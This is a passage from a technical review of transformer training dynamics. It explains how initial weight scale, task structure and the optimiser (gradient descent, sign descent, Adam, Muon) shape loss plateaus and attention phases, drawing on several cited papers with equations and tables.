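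The wait is so sensitive to ω₀ because the growth rate has two factors of ω, one from keeping the keys and queries separate and one from the output weight. With a merged key-query matrix, only the output weight's factor would remain, so growth would be exponential and the wait would depend on ln(1/ω₀) instead of 1/ω₀.

A longer context shortens this warm-up because every example contains information about the task, and more examples average out more of the noise. In the regression task of Zucchet and colleagues, a longer context instead lengthened the plateau.

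In the convergence phase, the leading head's ω approaches 1/√d_i, and the other heads' output weights for that task shrink to nearly zero. Attention remains spread over many tokens. The sum of the squared attention weights ends near e/T, where e is about 2.72, as it would if attention were spread evenly over about 37% of the tokens. Averaging over many similar inputs suppresses noise, and Chen and colleagues prove that concentrating on a few tokens would increase the error. In the lookup task of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, matching examples have exact labels, so attention can exclude all the others without reducing accuracy.

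A simulation with three heads, three equally strong tasks, 30 input dimensions and 100 noise-free examples shows the three phases. Each head started ahead on a different task and ended up solving that task. The leading terms of the theory give a final loss of 0.21 here, compared with 0.45 for the best single head. The ratio of these losses approaches three only when the context is much longer than the input dimension.

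The common initial attention strength ω₀ sets the length of the warm-up, while differences in the initial output weights determine which head learns which task. The theorem requires the leading head's output weight to exceed the others by at least a fixed fraction, so it does not cover heads that start almost equal. It also does not cover initialization with ordinary random matrices, because the aligned start depends on task directions that a model would normally have to learn.

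## Small initial weights and losses that fall in steps

In the multi-head model of Chen, Sheen and colleagues, starting with attention ten times weaker made the plateau ten times longer. With a merged key-query matrix, the plateau would have grown only logarithmically. The difference comes from how many small weights the model multiplies together.

### How long it takes to leave a saddle point

Suppose a prediction depends on a product of weights that all start near zero. The slope for each weight then contains the product of the others, so none of them can grow quickly while the others are small. As long as the error has barely changed, two weights x and y follow

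dx/dt = c·y, dy/dt = c·x

where c measures how strongly the product would reduce the loss. A value v, a key k and a query q follow

dv/dt = c·kq, dk/dt = c·vq, dq/dt = c·vk

Multiplying each of these equations by its own weight gives c·vkq on the right every time. The squares v², k² and q² therefore change at the same rate, and the differences between them stay constant. If all the weights start at the same size u₀, they remain equal, and a single number u describes them. This is the balance assumption, and it leaves one equation for each case:

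two factors: du/dt = cu, so u = u₀·exp(ct)

three factors: du/dt = cu², so u = u₀/(1 − c·u₀·t)

With two factors, u reaches 1 after a time of ln(1/u₀)/c. With three, it goes to infinity at 1/(c·u₀). The approximation fails shortly before that, but by then the plateau is over. With more factors the wait grows even faster, as these times for c = 1 show:

| Starting size u₀ | Two factors | Three factors | Four factors |
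|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

Reducing u₀ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the wait when the product has two factors and multiplies it by ten when it has three. A third factor also makes the plateau flatter. For u₀ = 0.01, the product of two factors is 0.01 halfway through the wait and 0.4 after nine tenths of it. The product of three factors is 0.000008 and 0.001 at the same fractions of its wait.

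The balance assumption matters most when one weight starts much larger than the others. If v starts at 1 and the key and query start at 0.01, v hardly changes at first, and the other two follow the two-factor equation. The wait is then about 4.6/c instead of 100/c. Differences among weights that are all small usually change the wait only by a constant factor. The signs also matter. If the three weights are exactly equal in size and their product has the wrong sign, they shrink towards the saddle point instead of leaving it.

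### Linear attention: one drop or several

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, found both laws in a single task, in-context linear regression. Each prompt contains N examples with random D-dimensional inputs. The model has no softmax, so each token's weight is its score divided by N. These weights need not be positive or sum to one, so attention cannot sharpen in the usual sense. The plateau ends when the value, key and query weights have grown enough to affect the prediction. Training the values also brings back the saddle points that Bai and Huang's model lacks.

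With a merged key-query matrix, each head multiplies two trainable parts, the matrix and a value weight. Training can stop only at zero or at the best solution, so the loss has one plateau and one drop. The plateau lasts about

(τ/‖Λ²‖)·ln(1/w₀)

where τ sets the unit of time and w₀ is the norm of the initial value weights. Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction, and ‖Λ²‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Λ². This is the two-factor law with c = ‖Λ²‖/τ.

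If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the whole training path has an exact formula. For D = 4 and N = 31, the formula predicts that the model's output is halfway through its rise at 2.4τ for w₀ = 0.01 and at 3.6τ for w₀ = 0.001. The rise from 10% to 90% of the final output takes 1.1τ in both cases, so a smaller w₀ delays the drop in loss without slowing it.

The loss drops only once because the merged matrix starts to grow in all input directions together. Directions with less variance take longer to reach their final values, but they share a value weight that is already large, so they do not have to leave another saddle point.

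With separate matrices, each head multiplies a value weight, a key and a query. In the simplest version, the key and the query are single vectors, and a head can handle only one input direction. During the first plateau, the key and query vectors turn towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. If λ is the variance in that direction, the balanced equation is

τ·dv/dt = λ²v² − λ³(1 + (1 + S/λ)/N)·v⁵

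where S is the total variance of the inputs. The last term is negligible while v is small, so the wait is about τ/(λ²v₀), the three-factor law with c = λ²/τ.

Once the first head has grown, the model predicts the part of the label that depends on this direction, and the gradient along it vanishes. The other heads' weights are still close to zero, so training is at another saddle point. The next head then grows along the direction with the next largest variance. For D = 4, the model can represent 16 functions at which training could stop, but training from small initial weights passes through only five of them, including the initial and final ones.

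Each drop therefore adds one principal component, as statisticians call these directions of greatest variance. A model stopped between two drops performs regression using only the components learned so far. Zhang and colleagues derived the loss on each plateau, and their formula gives these values for inputs with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Drop | Variance λ of the new direction | Loss after the drop, N = 31 | Loss after the drop, very large N | 1/λ² |
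|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0 | 100 |

The last column, multiplied by τ/v₀, estimates when each drop would happen if every head grew only along its own direction from the same initial size. The actual times also depend on how much a head has grown during the earlier plateaus. That growth depends on the random initial weights, so later drops vary more from run to run.

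Simulations with these variances and four heads agreed with the theory. In six runs from different random starts, the loss fell in four steps and paused at the predicted levels. In the run whose weights the researchers plotted, the value weights closely followed the balanced equation, and a new key vector aligned with the next direction at each drop. With 32 and 64 dimensions, the loss curves had similar shapes but were noisier. When the researchers put the softmax back, the merged model's loss still fell in one drop and the separate model's loss fell in several, with much slower training between them.

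Both versions converge to the same solution, approximately least-squares regression. Context length changes only the height of the plateaus and does not appear in either waiting time, unlike in the models of Zucchet and colleagues and of Chen, Sheen and colleagues.

In ordinary transformers, each head has several pairs of key and query vectors. In this model, the R pairs in a head share one value weight. The first pair has to grow together with the value weight. After that, the remaining pairs grow much faster because only their key and query vectors are still small. In simulations with eight input directions, the loss had eight clear plateaus for R = 1, four for R = 2 and two for R = 4. A long plateau therefore marks the start of a new head rather than a new direction.

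The sequence also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses the same kind of model and finds that an idealised version of the Muon optimiser learns all heads at the same time.

### An earlier result for softmax attention

In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) proved that a simplified transformer with softmax attention learns in discrete stages. They made the key, query, value and output matrices of every head diagonal, so the model depends on these weights only through the products of corresponding key and query entries and of corresponding value and output entries. The theorem allows any number of layers and heads but assumes that only the attention weights are trained.

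Each pair of entries follows the two-factor equation with its own constant g. From an initial size of about α, a pair takes time ln(1/α)/|g| to grow large, so the pair with the strongest gradient grows large first. The others are still tiny when it does. If α is 10⁻⁸, a pair with half the gradient has only reached 10⁻⁴ by then.

The loss then drops within a time that does not depend on α, the gradients for the other pairs change, and the next plateau begins. Each stage lasts for a time of Θ(log(1/α)) and adds at most one significant entry. It therefore raises the rank of one head's key-query or value-output product by at most one. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on, which for a diagonal matrix is the number of nonzero entries.)

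Attention here involves four small factors, but the plateau lengthens only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink, because the factors grow in pairs. As in other softmax models, uniform attention lets the value-output entries grow first if the average of the tokens is useful. After that, only the two key-query factors are still small.

Linear attention lacks this shortcut because its output is zero when its scores are zero. In-context regression lacks it even with softmax attention, because the average label in a prompt is uncorrelated with the query's label. The task and the architecture therefore both affect how strongly the length of the plateau depends on initialisation.

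The proof requires gradient flow and smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU. It also makes three assumptions about the course of training:

- Only one pair of entries becomes large at a time.
- Each plateau is at a strict minimum with respect to the entries that are already large.
- Small disturbances at the start of a stage do not change where it ends.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the theory by training one diagonal head to imitate another on 1,000 random sequences of ten tokens. They varied α from 0.1 down to 10⁻³². The steps in the loss were partly visible at 0.01 and became sharper as α shrank. When they added noise to the weights during training, the weights returned to their previous paths, in line with the last two assumptions. Values of α as small as 10⁻³² are practical only because a two-factor wait grows logarithmically as α shrinks. Going from 0.01 to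 10⁻³² makes that wait 16 times as long, whereas a three-factor wait would become 10³⁰ times as long.

They then trained ordinary transformers with full matrices, default initial weights and the Adam optimiser. The models were vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. All used the cross-entropy loss, which the theorem excludes because the weights can keep growing without reaching a minimum.

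Random initial matrices already have a high rank, so the researchers measured the stable rank of each product's change since the start of training. Stable rank is a smooth version of rank that is close to 1 when a single direction dominates. It rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the initial matrices. In a six-layer vision transformer, smaller initial weights made both patterns more pronounced. These runs support the theory's account of how the weights change, but the researchers did not time any plateaus in them, so the logarithmic law remains untested in ordinary transformers.

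### Counting only the small layers

Does a network with many layers have to wait for all of them? Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that only the layers with small initial weights matter. Their networks are fully connected and contain no attention. The first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at a scale of about 1. The time to leave the first saddle point is then

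- Θ(1/Γ) for r = 1
- Θ(log(1/ε)/Γ) for r = 2
- Θ(1/(Γε^(r−2))) for r ≥ 3

Here Γ replaces c. It is the norm of the average product of input and label, so it measures how strongly the two correlate. The total number of layers affects only the constant.

The theorem also relaxes the balance assumption. Smooth nonlinear activations do not conserve the differences between squared layer norms exactly, but the error is very small near zero, and approximate balance lasts until the escape. The small layers can start at different sizes, as long as they are all of order ε.

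In simulations with one to six small layers, Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant for each r at the smallest initial scale. The formula then closely predicted the escape times at the other scales. It also worked for networks with r between 2 and 5 trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

Two conditions limit how far these results carry over. If the input and the label have no linear correlation, Γ is zero, and any escape depends on weaker effects with a different timescale. A network with a single output number also simultaneously learns all the target features that drive the first escape, so small weights alone do not make its loss fall in steps. For example, Zhang and colleagues show that the merged version of linear attention is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with one output, and its loss drops only once.

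The theorem does not cover attention, but counting small factors gives the right law in several attention models. In a later stage of the analysis in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, the value and feedforward weights are large and approximately fixed. The equations for the keys and queries then become linear, so these weights grow exponentially, as expected for two small factors. In the next-token model of *Focus and Dilution*, the embedding and output weights grow first, and Chen and colleagues also find that this first stage has length Θ(log(1/ε)).

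### Varied tasks shorten the wait

The other quantity in these formulas, c, depends on the data. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed the data to find out why training on several kinds of tasks can shorten the plateau. They used linear attention with separate key and query matrices and a small, balanced start. The rule behind each prompt's labels came from one of two groups. Each group used only some of the possible directions, and the two groups shared some of them. For comparison, they used a single group that covered all the directions equally.

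Shared directions appear in the rules of both groups, so they have a stronger average gradient. The model learns them first, in a slow phase that causes the plateau. The value weight has grown by the end of this phase, and the model then learns the remaining directions quickly. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the convergence time depends mainly on the number of shared directions.

The balanced equations give a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose the two groups together cover 12 directions and share four of them. With keys and queries of initial size α, the first plateau lasts about 2.9/α, compared with 3.5/α for the single group. In this calculation, diversity shortens the plateau by about 15%, but the plateau's length is still inversely proportional to α.

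The effect also appeared in GPT-2 models trained on regression prompts. The loss fell sooner when the tasks came from several groups with shared directions, and also when training mixed linear, sparse linear and leaky-ReLU functions.

### Are practical initial weights small enough?

Most of these theories assume initial weights far smaller than those in common use. This is a serious objection, especially to the three-factor law. Starting the weights at 0.5 instead of 0.01 shortens the estimated wait from 100/c to 2/c, and training then hardly begins near a saddle point.

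Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by varying the initial scale from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 for merged weights and from 0.02 to 0.8 for separate ones. Larger initial weights shortened every plateau. At the largest scales, the plateaus disappeared and the loss fell fastest at the start, as it does when a model can fit the data by changing its weights only slightly. They note that practical initialisations often lie between the two extremes. At intermediate scales, their loss curves looked like a mixture of both shapes, and they compare these curves to those of real language models.

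A plateau can be long even with ordinary initial weights if c is small. In the regression task of Zucchet and colleagues, c is about 1/4,100 for 64 dimensions and 512 tokens. The plateau comes from the long context and high dimension, and larger initial weights would remove much less of it than in linear attention. In a transformer with standard initial weights, a long plateau is therefore more likely to come from a weak signal in the data than from the size of the weights alone.

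## Next-token prediction on Markov chains: attention focuses and then spreads

In most of the models covered so far, attention that has settled on a token stays there. Chen and colleagues analyse an exception in *Focus and Dilution*. They trained a one-layer model to predict the next token in a random sequence. Its attention first moved to the most frequent token, but most tokens later attended to it less.

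### One frequent token and many rare ones

The sequences come from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one. With probability λ, the chain repeats the current token. Otherwise, it draws the next token according to fixed frequencies. One token has a high frequency π₁, and the other d − 1 tokens share the rest equally, so each has frequency π₂ = (1 − π₁)/(d − 1). With four tokens, λ = 0.8 and π₁ = 0.75, the probability that the frequent token comes next is 95% after itself and 15% after a rare token.

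The model has four trainable matrices: an embedding matrix that turns each token into a vector, separate query and key matrices, and an output layer, which the paper calls a projection. There is no value matrix, so the embeddings also serve as values. All four matrices start with random entries of typical size ε and train together under gradient flow. The analysis assumes unlimited data and very long sequences, in which each token's share of the context equals its frequency. Uniform attention therefore gives the frequent token a total attention weight of π₁.

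The model also has no residual connection, so it has to attend to tokens of the same kind in the context to use the current token. With a residual connection, it could solve this task without attention. The later stages therefore depend on the simplification of omitting that connection.

### Stage 1: learning the frequencies

When all weights are small, of order ε, the gradients for the embedding and output matrices are also of order ε. The gradients for the query and key matrices are of order ε⁵ because they contain the embeddings and the output layer as extra factors. With ε = 0.01, the query and key gradients are about a hundred million times smaller than the others, so attention stays nearly uniform.

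Meanwhile, the embedding and output matrices grow exponentially, as expected for a product of two small factors. They grow along a single direction, so both become close to rank one. All token vectors line up, with lengths proportional to the tokens' frequencies. The output layer raises the predictions for tokens more frequent than 1/d and lowers the rest.

Chen and Luo had already proved this alignment, which they call condensation, in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*. In their synthetic experiments, the effective rank of the query and key matrices, a measure of how many directions each matrix uses, dropped abruptly once the updates to the embedding and output weights had subsided. Chen and colleagues add that in Markov data the token frequencies determine the direction of the first alignment.

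According to their appendix, this stage lasts about

ln(1/ε) / (‖π‖·‖π − 1/d‖)

plus a constant that does not depend on ε. Here ‖π‖ is the norm of the list of frequencies, and ‖π − 1/d‖ is the norm of their differences from 1/d. If all tokens were equally frequent, the second norm would be zero and this mechanism would not start at all.

At the end of this stage, the model predicts each token with its overall frequency, regardless of the current token. In the example with four tokens, the loss has fallen from 1.39 to 0.84, while the best possible loss is 0.34. Training has reached a second saddle point, where the gradients for the embedding and output matrices are zero and the query and key matrices are still close to zero.

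### Stage 2: attention focuses on the frequent token

Only the query and key matrices can leave this saddle. Each drives the other, and along one direction both grow like exp(ct), with

c = λκ⁴V² / (‖π − 1/d‖·‖π‖³)

κ is the size that the embedding and output matrices have reached, and V measures how unequal the token frequencies are. V is the variance of the frequency of a token picked at random from a sequence, which here equals π₁(1 − π₁)(π₁ − π₂)².

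The time attention takes to grow is inversely proportional to the repetition probability λ, so halving λ doubles it. The length of the first stage does not change with λ because it depends only on the frequencies. At λ = 0, successive tokens are independent, so there is no dependence for attention to learn and c is zero.

The effect of the frequencies is less simple. The following estimates use λ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01 and divide ln(1/ε) by the growth rate in each stage:

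| Frequent token's share π₁ | Number of tokens d | Growth rate in stage 1 | Growth rate c | Length of stage 1 | Time for attention to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.030 | 28 | 150 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 10 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.067 | 7 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.0022 | 5 | 2,100 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 19 | 1.2 |

With four tokens, c is largest when the frequent token makes up about three quarters of the data. At lower shares the token frequencies are too similar, and at higher shares the context contains so few other tokens that shifting attention hardly changes the average.

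Spreading the other half of the data over 100 rare tokens instead of three makes c about 130 times larger. The embedding and output matrices must grow larger to produce a frequency ratio of 100 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, and c depends on the fourth power of their size. The plateau at the second saddle can therefore be much longer than the first stage or too short to notice, depending on the data.

Attention now moves to the frequent token for every query, although this improves predictions only when the query is the frequent token itself. The frequent token usually follows itself, so after it the model should predict that token with a probability above its overall frequency, and after a rare token with a probability below it. The gradient for the scores points in opposite directions for the two kinds of query. But all embeddings lie along one line and point the same way, so the score that token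 i gives to token j is a single adjustable number times π_i·π_j. All queries share this number, and the frequent token, which has the longest embedding, influences it most. As the number grows, rare tokens also attend more to the frequent token, which makes their predictions worse.

### Stage 3: the focus weakens

The model can correct the error by changing the embeddings. They still lie along one line, so a single coordinate describes each one. Chen and colleagues prove that a weighted difference between the frequent token's coordinate and the rare tokens' coordinates starts at zero and then grows exponentially, driven by the growing attention scores.

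A small example shows why this weakens the focus. Let the frequent token have coordinate 2 and make up three quarters of the context, and let each score be the product of two coordinates:

| Coordinate of rare tokens | Share of attention that a rare token gives to the frequent one | Share that the frequent token gives to itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 98% |
| 0 | 75% | 99% |
| −0.5 | 46% | 99.8% |

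As the rare tokens' coordinate shrinks to zero, their attention returns to uniform. Once the coordinate turns negative, they attend mainly to each other, while the frequent token continues to attend to itself.

The paper concludes from the theorem that the two kinds of coordinate cannot move in the same direction. A growing difference between them does not quite imply this, since both could rise at different speeds. The theorem also describes only the start of the stage, near the second saddle, so it does not establish how long the weakening takes. The experiments support the paper's account more directly, because the rare tokens' embeddings did shrink.

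### Stage 4: telling the rare tokens apart

The model can now distinguish the frequent token from the rare ones, but it cannot distinguish the rare tokens from one another, so after each rare token it predicts the average of what follows all of them. If the rare tokens are exactly equally frequent, training can get stuck here because the gradient is zero and, to first order, no small disturbance grows.

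Unequal token frequencies let the embeddings move off the old line. Chen and colleagues show this for three tokens, two of them rare, by raising the frequency of one rare token by δ and lowering the other's by δ. A new embedding direction then grows at a rate of order δ, while any growth along the old line has a rate of at most order δ². Halving δ should therefore roughly double the time the model takes to start separating the two rare tokens. The calculation assumes fully saturated attention and excludes special parameter values for which two terms cancel.

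They suggest that the cycle then restarts with the next most frequent token, because once the model has learned the first token, the remaining tokens form a smaller version of the same problem. This is a hypothesis based on experiments, not a theorem.

### The cycle in synthetic data and real text

In the synthetic experiments, the model had 256-dimensional embeddings and trained on 100,000 sequences of 20 tokens. The main text gives the frequencies of four tokens as 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, but the appendix describes frequencies that halve from each token to the next. The researchers measured the alignment of the weight vectors, the lengths and directions of the embeddings, and the attention between each pair of tokens.

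All four stages appeared. The embedding and output matrices became nearly rank one while the query and key matrices still looked random. Between steps 350 and 550, all tokens gave more attention to the most frequent token. After that, the most frequent token continued to attend to itself, while the others attended to it less and their embeddings shrank. The embeddings of the rarer tokens then grew in a new direction, and the pattern repeated for the second most frequent token.

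The timing matched the theory less closely. Under the theory, the loss falls as the model learns the frequencies, and attention grows only afterwards. In the experiment, the loss fell substantially as the query and key matrices aligned, so the first two stages seem to have overlapped. The runs also used Adam and a single initial scale, so they cannot show whether the stages lengthen with log(1/ε) or whether c is the correct growth rate.

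Chen and colleagues trained the same one-layer architecture on real text, with one pass through WikiText and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They tracked the three most frequent tokens and three less frequent ones. On WikiText, attention from the token "continue" first spread out, then focused on the whitespace token, spread out again and finally focused on "continue" itself. The whitespace embedding grew throughout, while the other embeddings shrank for a while.

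| Stage | Synthetic data | WikiText | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and output matrices align | Visible | Not reported | Not reported |
| Attention focuses on frequent tokens | Visible | Visible, on whitespace | Visible, on words such as "the" and "a" |
| The focus weakens | Visible | Visible, with shrinking embeddings | Visible, with shrinking embeddings |
| A new embedding direction opens | Visible | Not measured directly | Not measured directly |
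| The cycle repeats | Visible | Not clearly shown | Not clearly shown |

On both datasets, tokens ended up attending largely to themselves, as expected if the model predicts each word mainly from the one before it. This supports the Markov chain as a model of early training. However, the lack of a residual connection also pushes the model towards this pattern, so attention may end up focused differently in a standard transformer.

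### Several useful positions

In a higher-order Markov chain, the next token depends on several earlier ones, so a model has to learn which tokens to attend to as well as what to predict. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, used a chain in which the next token depends on the previous 12, divided into three groups of four. The chain averages the tokens in each group, multiplies each average by a fixed matrix and adds the results to get the next token's probabilities. By default, each group's matrix is 1.7 times as large as that of the next older group, so more recent groups have more influence on the prediction.

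A single attention layer can solve this task with three heads, one for each group. The researchers trained a one-block transformer with three heads on 9,000 sequences over a vocabulary of 50 tokens. The heads did not divide the work from the start:

| Training step | Attention of the three heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Uniform |
| 60 | All on the most important group, with some attention left on the second |
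| 300 | Two on the most important group, one on the second |
| 1,000 | One on each group |

These steps are snapshots and do not mark the exact ends of the plateaus. To check what the model had learned at each step, Yüksel and colleagues trained other transformers given only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions first came close to those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model, and finally the 12-token model. The full model therefore learned each group's position and matrix together, and each new attention pattern added information needed for the prediction.

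In the full transformer, attention to the current token was weaker than attention to the rest of its group, because the residual connection also passes that token directly to the output.

### Why the heads start together

For the theory, Yüksel and colleagues replaced next-token prediction with regression and each group with a single position. Each head has its own value matrix and one attention score per position, much like the single head in Zucchet and colleagues' model. Each position k has a target matrix, whose size m_k measures the position's importance.

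Training starts with zero value matrices and uniform attention, so the value matrices again change first. Attention to a position then grows by about t²m_k²/(2T³), minus the average of this quantity over all T positions. With 40 positions, three of which have importances m_k of 2.89, 1.7 and 1, attention to these three has risen by about 6%, 2% and 0.5% of its initial value at t = 5. All heads receive nearly the same gradient, so they all attend most to the same position.

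For identical heads, the researchers prove that attention converges entirely to the most important position, with each of the h heads contributing 1/h of that position's target matrix. They call this the competitive phase. If the heads initially differ by a small amount ε, the differences grow at most exponentially, so the heads stay close to this path for a time of at least order log(1/ε). In an experiment with the attention weights initialized to zero, the heads stayed identical and the model learned only the first pattern. Smaller nonzero initial weights slowed training.

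### Leaving a position that already has all the attention

The later plateaus, unlike the first, arise because attention is already concentrated. By the end of the competitive phase, each head gives almost all its attention to one position, so the softmax barely responds to changes in the scores. If a head gives a small share b of its attention to other positions, its value matrix changes at a rate of order b, while its attention at first changes at a rate of order b³.

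The paper does not derive the length of this wait, but its simplified equations allow a rough estimate. Let v be the part of the head's value matrix that matches the second position's target. As long as b is small,

dv/dt = m₂b, db/dt = 2m₂vb²

Dividing the second equation by the first gives db/dv = 2vb, so b = b₀·exp(v²). Under the first equation, v then reaches infinity after time √π/(2m₂b₀), or about 0.89/(m₂b₀). For m₂ = 1.7, a head with 1% of its attention left on the second position takes about 50 units of time to shift its attention there, and a head with 0.1% takes about 500. The more sharply attention has focused on the first position, the longer the next plateau lasts.

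While one head shifts its attention from the first position to the second, the other heads compensate. Suppose the moving head's value matrix has a component of 1.7 for the second position, but the head still gives 40% of its attention to the first. It then wrongly applies 0.68 of the second position's matrix to the first token. The two remaining heads cancel this by each learning −0.34 of the same matrix, and the correction fades as the moving head finishes its shift. Yüksel and colleagues call this the cooperative phase and observed the negative components both in simulations of the equations and in a stripped-down transformer.

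The theorems show that the moving head ends up with all its attention on the second position, and the argument extends to later heads and positions. The proof assumes that the other heads adjust much faster than the moving one, that the moving head has already begun to reduce the loss, and that it never returns fully to the first position. The theorems don't give a formula for when each head starts to move.

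A simulation with three heads and the importances above shows the resulting steps. The researchers set the start of the second stage at t = 25 and that of the third at t = 300. The importances determine the height of each plateau:

| Positions learned | Remaining squared error | Share of the initial error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 100% |
| First | 3.9 | 32% |
| First and second | 1.0 | 8% |
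| All three | 0 | 0% |

The third stage was the slowest. The simplified equations, restarted at the beginning of each stage, closely followed the full simulation.

### What changes the number of steps

The steps become less distinct as the groups become more similar in importance. With an importance ratio of 1.5 between successive groups, the transformer's loss fell in three clear steps, and with a ratio of 1.3 the steps partly merged. When the groups were equally important, only two steps remained. Small random differences determined which group the model learned first, and it then learned the other two together.

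Training on fewer sequences also reduced the number of steps. With 600 sequences, the model gave very little attention to the third group, even after it had begun to overfit. Models trained on the smallest datasets therefore used only the most important positions, which Yüksel and colleagues interpret as an automatic limit on complexity when training stops early. The steps remained with unlimited data, with SGD in place of AdamW, and with a second transformer block. The model still learned the groups in order of importance when the most important group was the furthest away.

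### When early attention is misleading

The two tasks differ in whether a score can rise for one query without also rising for others. In the positional task, each head has a separate score for each position, so a position gains attention only if it improves the prediction. In the Markov chain task of Chen and colleagues, the scores depend on embeddings that initially all lie along one line, so rare tokens cannot yet have their own attention patterns and get the pattern that suits the frequent token.

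Sharp attention in the middle of training therefore means something different in each task. At step 60 in the positional task, all three heads attend to positions that the final model still uses, although two will later move elsewhere. Between steps 350 and 550 in the synthetic Markov experiment, the rare tokens increasingly attend to a token that is merely frequent, and the model has to unlearn this before its predictions at those tokens can become accurate.

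## Sign gradient descent, preconditioning and Muon: how the update rule changes the phases

Gradient descent is slow near a saddle point because each step is proportional to the gradient, which is tiny there. Some update rules don't depend on the gradient's size. The simplest is sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the learning rate η at each step, down if its gradient is positive and up if it is negative.

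To compare the two rules, take weights whose product should equal 1, with the loss ½(1 − xy)² for two weights or ½(1 − vkq)² for three. All weights start at the same small positive size. With η = 0.01, they reach 0.5 after about this many steps:

| Starting size | Gradient descent, two weights | Gradient descent, three weights | Sign descent, two or three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 175 | 810 | 40 |
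| 0.01 | 410 | 9,800 | 49 |
| 0.001 | 640 | 100,000 | 50 |

For sign descent, the starting size hardly matters. An exact saddle point still stops both rules, since a slope of zero has no sign.

Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, behaves similarly to sign gradient descent. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square. If both averages covered only the latest step, the result would be the gradient divided by its absolute value, which is its sign. This similarity also fits the shorter plateaus that Adam produced in the regression task of Zucchet and colleagues.

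Adam's full equations are hard to analyse, so Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied sign descent instead in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*. They cite experiments by Kunstner and colleagues, who trained transformers without random batches and found that sign descent came closer than gradient descent to Adam's performance.

### A signal token and a noise token

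Each example in their task has two tokens in random order. The signal token is yμ, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and μ is a fixed vector with a 1 in its first coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The noise token has s nonzero coordinates at random positions, never the first, with values drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_p. It contains no information about the label, but every training example has its own, so a model can also fit the training set by memorising which noise goes with which label.

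The model has one softmax attention layer with separate query and key matrices of m_k rows each, and a value matrix of m_v rows for each of the two classes. A fixed final layer subtracts the average output of one class's value rows from that of the other. Both tokens act as queries, and the model sums the two attention-weighted averages. All trainable weights start as random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ₀, and there are n training examples.

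Li and colleagues track the inner products between weight rows and tokens, called responses here. One step changes a row's response to the signal by η, because the signal has only one nonzero coordinate. If the noise tokens have no coordinates in common, the step changes the response to a noise token by η times the sum of the absolute values of its s coordinates, or about 0.8·ησ_p·s. These amounts stay the same throughout training, so the proof only has to follow the signs.

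### The four stages

The value weights move first. The average value response to a noise token starts at about σ₀σ_p√s/√m_v, because it averages m_v random numbers. Dividing this by the change per step, ησ_p·s, gives the length of the first stage. After this stage, the value response to each training noise token has the same sign as its example's label and grows steadily. The value response to the signal also grows, but much more slowly.

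More attention to noise tokens now lowers the training loss. A noise token's score for itself is a sum of products, one for each row, of a query response q and a key response k. Training raises each product by moving q in the direction of k's sign and k in the direction of q's sign. If q and k have the same sign, both grow in magnitude. If q = 3 and k = −1, they first shrink in magnitude to 2 and 0, then k becomes positive and both grow. This is how the signs of the query and key responses to noise come to agree in the second stage.

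In the third stage, the query and key responses to the signal start to move away from their random starting values. The direction for each row's query response depends on the row's key responses to all the training noise tokens, each multiplied by its example's label. These products are about equally large, so the query response moves in the direction of whichever sign is more common. If 12 of 20 products are positive, it rises. The key response to the signal moves the opposite way, which lowers the attention scores from noise tokens to the signal.

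Attention changes in the fourth stage. The noise token's score for itself is about m_k(tησ_p·s)² after t steps, and its attention to the signal falls rapidly once this score reaches about 1. The gradient through that attention vanishes with it, and a weaker gradient from the signal token takes over. This gradient changes the outvoted key responses to noise, and later the outvoted query responses, until they have the same sign as the row's query response to the signal.

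The next table shows when each stage ends, up to logarithmic factors, and compares this with a simulation. The simulation used 2,000 dimensions, with n = 20, s = 80, σ_p = 0.22, m_v = 20, m_k = 100, σ₀ = 0.0022 and η = 0.0001.

| Stage | What moves | End time | Formula with the simulation's values | Step in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Value responses to noise | σ₀/(η√(m_v·s)) | 0.6 | 2 |
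| 2 | Query and key responses to noise | σ₀n/(η√s) | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | Query and key responses to the signal | σ₀/η | 22 | 40 |
| 4 | The noise token's attention, then the outvoted responses | 1/(η√m_k·σ_p·s) | 56 | 2,000 |

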